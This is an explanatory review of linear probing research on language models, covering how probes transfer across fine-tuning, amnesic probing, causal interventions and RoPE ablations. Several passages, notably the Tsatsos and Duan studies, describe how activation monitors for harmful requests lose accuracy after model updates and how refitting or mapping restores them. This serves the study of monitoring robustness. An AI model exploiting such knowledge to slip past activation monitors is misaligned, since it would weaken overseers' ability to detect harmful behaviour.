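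### A signal that rotates by 90 degrees

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. In the original model, the first is 1 for long texts and −1 for short ones, and the second reflects how formal the text is. A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs the first number, so it separates long texts from short ones perfectly. Fine-tuning then rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x).

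| Text | Original state | State after rotation | Transferred probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Long, informal | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Short, formal | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Short, informal | (−1, −0.5) | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | −1 |

The transferred probe now reads formality. Of the four pairs of a long and a short text, it ranks one correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on two, for an AUC of 0.5. A refitted probe with weights (0, 1) has an AUC of 1.0. The length information is still there, and if the later layers have adjusted to the rotation, the model can use it as effectively as before.

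Smaller rotations lower the transferred probe's AUC much less. If long and short texts form two round clouds of equal width, a rotation by θ reduces the probe's separation to cos θ times the original d′. The table uses the earlier formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2) for a signal with an original d′ of 3.

| Rotation | d′ of the transferred probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 |
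| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −3.0 | 0.02 |

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so two random directions in them are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. If a model re-encoded length in an unrelated direction, a transferred probe would therefore perform at roughly chance.

### Transfer to distilled and chat models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the rotation and how much it affected the probes' performance. The probes distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos trained them on four base models, which had not been trained as assistants, and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was a distilled model, fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and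 the other was the developer's own chat model.

Tsatsos measured rotation by taking the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one in each model and computing the angle between the two directions.

| Base model (its own AUC) | Successor | Rotation | Transferred AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
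| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The transferred probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With a simpler probe based on the class averages, average AUC fell by at most 0.030 at any layer, including the late ones.

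The rotation did make the transferred probes perform slightly worse. Refitted probes beat them in all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. The comparison with the base model doesn't show this loss because separation had also become slightly easier in the successors, which roughly made up for it.

For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts that a transferred probe keeps 82% to 86% of the separation that a refitted probe finds. The transferred probes actually kept 88% to 98%. A likely reason is that some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The results for the chat models did not consistently differ from the rule's predictions.

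The distilled models also show that a threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks prompts well. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%.

For comparison, Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, including whether a prompt was longer than the median. Distillation rotated this length direction more than the harm direction in all four families. A transferred length probe might therefore lose more accuracy than the harm probes did, but Tsatsos didn't measure its accuracy. The rotation angle predicted the harm probes' loss poorly, so we can't infer a length probe's loss from it.

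### When transferred probes fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found transfer much less reliable. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models to detect properties such as harmful requests and personal information, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Depending on the type of LoRA, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC.

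Almost all of this loss came from a change in direction. In the cases Duan checked, probes refitted on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also got the original probes working again without any labels. He ran the same texts through both models, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped states. In the two-dimensional example, this map would turn every state back by 90 degrees.

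The two studies differ in many ways, including the properties they probe and the training. They also read different tokens, which may matter a great deal. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan used the last token of a chat-format prompt, where the model is about to start its answer.

Refitting a probe doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether probes could identify which task a prompt had paired with a given name. During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a transferred probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The other half could reflect lost information, but a non-linear encoding or a noisier signal would give the same result, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their result doesn't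 separate rotation from information loss.

### The text and the answer position

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared different places in the same prompt. The study covers six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to become assistants. Each prompt contained a German text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. The three sets of texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

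Laubrock trained probes for authorship on one version of a model and tested them on the other, in both directions. The transfer deficit is how much lower their d′ was than that of probes trained and tested on the same version. Laubrock standardised each version's hidden states separately, so a shift or rescaling of the entries couldn't cause a deficit.

For the average over the text's own tokens, the mean deficit across models was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. A ceiling effect limits this evidence: many probes for the newspaper and textbook texts had reached the highest d′ the test could measure, so they could have got somewhat worse without any visible change. The chat messages were harder, with a d′ of 1.30 to 2.48, and the largest deficit for them in any model was still only 0.16.

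At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the deficit grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts with a d′ of 3, a deficit of 0.7 would lower the AUC from 0.98 to 0.95, and a deficit of 1.9 would lower it to 0.78. Refitted probes also did worse after post-training in four of the six families, by 0.38 to 0.90 d′ on at least one set of texts. In those four, rotation explains only part of the change. Of the other two families, Apertus had mixed results and OLMo 2 showed no decline.

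A controlled experiment on OLMo 2 shows more clearly that a signal can move. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the base model on the same 20,000 conversations and added about 2,000 authorship questions to some of them. For newspaper texts, the deficit at the last token in the upper layers was 0.22 without the added questions and 2.09 with correctly answered ones. Refitted probes still had a d′ of 2.93 to 3.14, compared with 3.14 before, so the task had reorganised the answer position but left authorship readable there. Even questions with random answers produced a deficit of 0.86.

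### Locating the change

A changed hidden state in a late layer doesn't mean that the late layers' weights are responsible. Laubrock tested this by stitching the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other, and measured the d′ of the model's own answers rather than a probe's. The post-trained version was the one after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The table gives the results for textbook summaries. Both models have 32 layers.

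| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Lower layers from base, rest fine-tuned | Lower layers fine-tuned, rest from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (first 8) | −0.50 (first 8) |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16) | −0.48 (first 6) |

A few fine-tuned layers at the bottom brought the answers down to the fine-tuned level or below, even with base layers above them. Some hybrids fell outside the range of the two models they came from, so the exact values deserve little weight. On the chat messages, the early base layers again undid all or most of the effect of fine-tuning, but the early fine-tuned layers didn't reproduce that effect.

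Laubrock then used activation patching, which copies the hidden states of selected tokens from one version into the other while the model runs. At layer 16, copying the states of the text's tokens barely changed the answers. Copying the states of the tokens after the text, which pose the question and prompt the answer, carried over the whole difference between the versions. In both models, only the tokens after the text mattered from layer 14 onwards. In the lower layers, the text's tokens carried part of the change in Apertus and none in OLMo 2.

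The states of the text's tokens aren't always so stable. Laubrock repeated the work with true and false statements containing a negation, such as a claim that a city is *not* in China. Several base models judged these statements badly, although refitted probes could distinguish the true ones from the false ones perfectly. Post-training repaired the answers. In OLMo 2, the states of the statement's own tokens carried 82% of the repair at layer 12. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the repair had reached the tokens after the statement by about the middle of the network.

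These results concern authorship and truth, which the prompts asked about, and that is an important difference from length. They still suggest that after fine-tuning, a position signal at the text's tokens may well keep its direction, while a probe at the last token is more likely to need refitting. Someone who tests only a transferred probe at the last token could easily mistake a rotated length signal for a lost one.

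### How a token can regain lost information

In a decoder, the last token attends to the earlier tokens at every layer. Suppose its hidden state after layer 20 contains no trace of length. At layer 21, its attention heads still draw on the layer-20 states of all the earlier tokens. If the second-to-last token's state still encodes its position, 89, a head that attends to it can copy that number to the last token, giving it a usable estimate of the length again. The causal mask can also supply the 1/n signal again, and Mannes and colleagues found that later layers of image models can rebuild position.

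A dip in the middle of a layer profile therefore reflects a loss of information from one token's vector, not necessarily from the whole model. Finding out whether the model still has the information at that layer would require probing other tokens too. The best candidates are the final tokens of the text and any that follow it, since earlier ones can't reflect the total length.

The last layer is different because no attention layer comes after it. If length is truly missing from the last token's final hidden state, the model can't use it to choose the next token, except through effects length has already had on the scores. This affects only that one prediction, because when the model processes the next token, its attention heads use the earlier tokens' states at the input to each layer, never the output of the last layer. So a model could discard length at layer 34 for every token and still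 have it available at layer 33 throughout its answer.

### Linear and non-linear probes

Some signals can't be detected by any linear probe. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for every short text, but 1 for half of the long texts and −1 for the other half. Ranking the texts by this number gives an AUC of 0.5, whether the probe's weight is positive or negative. The number's square is 0 for every short text and 1 for every long one, so a probe that can approximate a square separates them perfectly. Chi and colleagues found a signal of this kind in untrained decoders, where the spread of the numbers shrinks with position.

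However, a non-linear probe can memorise more than a linear one, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model uses a non-linear code. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear probes with non-linear ones, which were networks with 64 hidden units, across the layers of 25 models. The two tasks were to identify a word's dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*, and its grammatical form, such as past tense.

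Accuracy for the dictionary form fell with depth, and the non-linear probe scored slightly higher than the linear one in most layers. Judged by accuracy alone, some of the information seems to have become non-linear, and Li and Subramani describe it that way in their summary of findings. But they also trained both probes on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang had proposed, and subtracted those scores from the scores on the real labels. On this measure the linear probe scored higher at early, middle and late depths, because the non-linear probe's advantage was larger on the random labels than on the real ones. Li and Subramani attribute some of the non-linear probe's extra accuracy to memorisation.

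The control is harsh for this task. The dictionary form and the random label both depend on the word being probed, so a probe that identifies the word does well on both, and the difference between the two accuracies is close to zero almost by design. The grammatical form gives a clearer result. The linear probe's English accuracy stayed near 0.9 or above at all depths, so a non-linear probe could add little.

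Non-linear probes can also do worse than linear ones. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares the two at 19 layers of four models that process speech, for information carried by the voice rather than the words. The non-linear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above. The paper concludes that linear probes extract nearly as much as any probe could, but it tested only one non-linear probe, a small network that may have overfitted its training data.

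*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines ten cases in which two common methods failed to read a model's answer from its intermediate layers. A small neural network, used as a non-linear probe, recovered the answer in five of them, and nothing the paper tried worked in the other five. The five successes don't prove that the model encoded the answer non-linearly. One of the failed methods, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer without fitting anything to the task, so a linear probe trained on the task might also have succeeded.

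For length, a fair comparison would train both probes on the same texts, with the same random-label control, and report results for each layer. No study of fine-tuning and input length appears to have done this. Haviv and colleagues' position probes were non-linear and still lost accuracy in the final layers, so a switch to a non-linear code probably doesn't fully explain the late decline in those decoders.

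### What "unrecoverable" can mean

Even if all three probes fail, a decoder has almost certainly not erased the length in the literal sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different inputs lead to different hidden states at the last token, and that training doesn't change this. Texts of 65 and 90 tokens are different inputs, so in principle someone who knew the model exactly could work out either text from its last-token hidden state alone and count the tokens.

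The proof shows only that the states differ, not that the difference is large or follows a simple pattern. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct a text from the last-layer states of all its tokens, notes that there is a single correct answer but that it is hard to compute efficiently. A probe trained on 200 texts cannot do this, and neither can the model's own output layer, which is nearly linear. A probe's failure on that state can therefore be evidence that the model cannot easily use the length there, even though the length is still mathematically present.

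## Does the model use the signal that the probe finds?

A probe can find a length signal in a model's hidden state that has no effect on the model's output. Each later block applies its own weights to the hidden state, and if those weights are orthogonal to every direction that encodes length, the length signal does not change what the block computes.

A probe also needs very little signal to succeed. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, among others. A probe could still identify speech sounds from that model's top layers with some accuracy. But in the reverse procedure, which reconstructed the hidden states from known properties, speech sounds contributed almost nothing. This small contribution doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the sounds. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

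### Removing the signal

The simplest test removes the direction that the probe uses. If w holds the probe's weights and h is a hidden state, the edited state is

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For h = (5, 1) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 6 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (2, −2). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for this text and for every other, so the probe can't tell long texts from short ones. A later block that reads only the first number gets 2 instead of 5. A block that subtracts the second number from the first gets 4 both before and after the edit, so it never used what the probe found.

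Removing one direction is rarely enough, as Ruscio and colleagues found for position, because a new probe may find the property along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear classifier, remove its directions, and train another on what remains. They repeat this until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

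They applied this to BERT's last hidden states and measured how often its word-prediction head still recovered masked words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words recovered, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4% (31.8%) | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name | 90.7% (86.1%) | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
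| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% (58.5%) | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The probes read parts of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but removing parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, while removing phrase starts lowered it by less than one. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, because accuracy on visible words rose from 94.0% to 94.2% after the removal. On masked words, which BERT was mainly trained to predict, the losses are small but larger than the control's, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little.

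The method can remove much more than its target. To erase grammatical relations from the visible words, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many random directions was enough to cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Two later methods change much less. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from beating a constant guess. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the BERT experiments with both methods because they should remove the target more precisely.

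Even a precise removal can also remove related information. Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position correlates with its grammatical role, so erasing one may damage the other. To check for this, they give the erased label back to the model, retrain the output layer and see whether accuracy recovers. For length, a researcher could give back the token count.

In a decoder, later layers can recompute length, so removing the length signal at one layer may have no effect even if the model uses it. A stricter test would remove the signal at every token in that layer and in all later layers.

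Models do use some position signals. In image models with added position vectors, Mannes and colleagues swapped the roughly 20 row and column features between patches without changing the picture, and classification accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points.

In other models, the result depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order. One quantity they probed for was depth, the number of brackets still open. In ([{}]), the depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the probe's directions from the residual stream did not lower the transformers' accuracy.

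Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. The model also uses depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that depth helps the attention head locate the partner.

### Adding or swapping the signal

Researchers can also add a multiple of w to the hidden state. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that probe directions can often be used for this kind of steering, and Merzouk and colleagues used it to change the length of answers. However, adding a large multiple may move the hidden state outside its normal range.

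Swapping avoids unrealistic values along w. If h₁ comes from a short text and h₂ from a long one, the edited state is

h₁ − (w·h₁)w/‖w‖² + (w·h₂)w/‖w‖²

This state combines the long text's value along w with the short text's content in every direction orthogonal to w. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, while swapping it tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

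All three edits rely on the probe and the model using the same direction. They may use different ones, because a probe's weights also cancel out other content that would make its prediction less accurate, so w can point partly along directions unrelated to length. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this on a probe for true and false statements, using a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. Removing features chosen for both how well they matched the probe's weights and how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen by match alone.

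Models also differ in how much they use a signal that a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to its broader category. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, these directions were readable and influenced which word the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, they were often readable but influenced the prediction only weakly.

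### A count that the model gets wrong

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, May 2026) reported that three small models miscount repeated words even though a linear probe can recover the number. Venkatesh gave five models a list of ten copies of "apple" and asked how many times the word appeared. Venkatesh trained the probes on the last token's hidden state, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 copies and holding out one prompt at a time.

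| Model | Answer for ten copies | Layer where the wrong answer settles | R² at that layer | R² at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 14 of 16 | 0.997 | Above 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 26 of 28 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 24 of 28 | 0.977 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | – | – | 0.84 |

At the last layer, probes score lower on the two models that answered correctly than on the two Llama models that failed. A probe's score at that layer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will output the correct number.

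Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace which number ranked highest at each layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 12 before the feed-forward block of layer 14 and 8 after it. Replacing that block's output with zeros didn't correct the errors. The answers for lists of 9 to 15 copies became 8 or 16, and the answer for 8 copies changed from a correct 8 to 7.

The block at layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B has a clearer role. Venkatesh replaced its output with the average output for lists of different words, then tested lists that repeated "apple" 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 times. The model answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, so three answers were right and three were off by one. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces led the model to answer 10 for ten copies.

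The probe can still read the correct count after the block has acted, so the block doesn't erase it, though Venkatesh describes the block as overwriting the count. The block seems to add a strong push towards a different answer.

It's also unclear whether the probe reads a count of apples. Each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that reads input length would get the same score. Qwen2.5-3B may also use length instead of the count. Given nine apples and one banana, it answered 10, the length of the list (Qwen2.5-7B answered 8). A better test would vary the number of apples while keeping the length of the list fixed. If the probe then failed, the models that miscount might never have counted the apples.

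The scores do pass the check at the embedding layer, where R² was −0.17 for Llama-3.2-1B, the value expected with no signal. The probe can then only guess the average of the 12 other counts, so its error is 13/12 of the distance between the held-out count and the overall average, and R² is 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17.

### "Know but don't tell"

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap when models had to look something up in a long prompt. The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model, all since overtaken by newer models. In one task, the prompt held 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. In the other, the model had to answer a question from one of 30 documents. Linear probes on the last token predicted which pair or document contained the answer.

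Lu and colleagues located the right pair almost every time with the best layer's probe. In both tasks, the probe was right more often than the model's own answer, wherever the relevant item was in the prompt, a gap they called "know but don't tell".

The probe's task was easier than the model's, however, because the probe chose among 100 pairs while the model had to reproduce a random 128-bit identifier. Locating a document also differs from finding the answer in it, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that locates the right document may still extract the wrong answer.

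They also found that for some positions in the prompt, the probe did best at a later layer and the model's answers were less accurate. Perhaps the location becomes available too late for the remaining layers to use it. The same correlation would appear if some positions were harder for both the probe and the model.

No later study appears to have repeated this test on newer models, but two have made related comparisons. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, measuring how much hidden states add to an error detector that already uses information from the output.

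For multiple-choice questions, the hidden states raised that detector's AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. For questions about whether an identifier exists, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the detector already had a nearly perfect score. So hidden states can contain information that the output lacks, but comparing them with the written answer alone may exaggerate how much.

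### Switching off RoPE one layer at a time

Disturbing the positional encoding in a single layer tests whether that layer needs it, which a probe can't do. In *Where Position Matters*, Liu, Kong and Liu (October 2026) switched off RoPE in one layer at a time in four pretrained decoders, leaving the causal mask and the other layers' rotations in place. They measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose on 500 texts. The table shows how much of the total rise came from the first and last quarters of the layers. If every layer needed RoPE equally, each quarter would account for 25%.

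| Model | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 79.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.4% | 24.6% |

In Llama-2-7B, the second layer alone accounts for 41% of the rise. Qwen3-30B is the exception, since its last quarter of layers contributes almost as much as it would if the rise were spread evenly. Some of the early concentration may be due to the method, because an error introduced in an early layer passes through all the later layers and can grow.

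In *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (April 2026), Rao altered RoPE in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time and ranked layers 0 to 9 of 32 as the most influential. This ranking seems to agree with the findings above, but the paper's own measurements contradict it. Rao defines influence as the size of the change in loss, which was smallest in layers 0 to 9 (0.001 to 0.013) and largest in layers 21 to 31 (0.035 to 0.065). Every change was negative, and Rao apparently ranked the values closest to zero as the highest.

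The corrected ranking isn't good evidence that late layers need RoPE either, because a negative change means that the predictions improved. The disturbance was also mild. Rao doubled the base, a constant that determines how much slower each pair of coordinates turns than the one before. This left the fastest pair unchanged and roughly halved the speed of the slowest, which turned by only 0.14 degrees over 1,024 tokens before the change. The April results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the October ones.

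A model trained from scratch, however, can do well without RoPE in its early layers. Liu and colleagues trained some models with RoPE in only half the layers. They chose those layers by how much each one gained from extra rotation early in training. With ordinary attention, most of the chosen layers were in the second half of the network. One model with a billion parameters had RoPE only in layer 10 and layers 14 to 26 (of 28, numbered from 0). Its loss was 2.758, slightly lower than the 2.785 of a model with RoPE in every layer. The causal mask may have given its early layers enough information about order.

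But late layers alone were not always enough. In a small model with a compressed form of attention, the chosen layers included the first three. Liu and colleagues got their worst result there when they gave RoPE only to the last ten of the 20 layers.

Image models also differ in whether rotations in early or late layers produce more of the positional pattern. In one of Mannes and colleagues' RoPE models, rotations in the first six layers alone produced 0.48 of the normal pattern, and rotations in the last six alone produced 0.71. In another, the first six produced 0.85 and the last six 0.50.

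### The growing weight on recent words

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied four decoders. For every layer, they used attribution to estimate how much the hidden state at each word contributed to the score of the next token. They slid a ten-word window through each text so that the same words appeared at every position in the window.

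The last two of the ten words received about 30% to 40% of the weight in the early layers, compared with 20% if all ten mattered equally. Their share rose with depth in all four models, and in the last layer nearly all the weight fell on the final word. The pattern hardly changed when Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words of a text. Correlations between the original and scrambled profiles were above 0.99.

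The result for the last layer follows from the architecture, since the output head predicts the next token from the final token's hidden state alone. Before the last layer, attention may already have copied information from earlier words into that state, which the method then attributes to the final word. The rising share could therefore mean that information collects at the end of the text as it moves through the network, so it doesn't prove that late layers depend more on word order.

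### Order without readable position

A late layer can depend on word order even when a probe finds little information about absolute position in its hidden states. With RoPE, an attention head can attend to the previous word even if neither word's hidden state encodes its position in the text. Switching off RoPE would then disrupt the layer's computation.

The evidence that this happens in real models is indirect. Qwen3-30B needs RoPE in the last quarter of its layers, but Liu and colleagues did not probe its hidden states. In the last layer of Lequeu and colleagues' RoPE encoder, a token's position within its sentence was much easier to read than its position in the document. This is consistent with the layer using local order, but probes alone can't show that it does.

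Results for Llama-3.2-3B from two of the studies suggest that a probe can also find a signal in layers where the model makes little use of it. The last quarter of the model's layers accounts for only 6% of the rise in loss when RoPE is removed. Yet in the instruction-tuned version, Venkatesh's probe had an R² of 0.93 at the last layer for a number that rises exactly with input length.

Wen and colleagues' length-dependent model must use length somewhere, but probes that succeed at every layer can't show where. Researchers could find out by removing the length signal from a given layer onwards, repeating this with each layer as the starting point, and checking for which starting layers the output stops depending on length.
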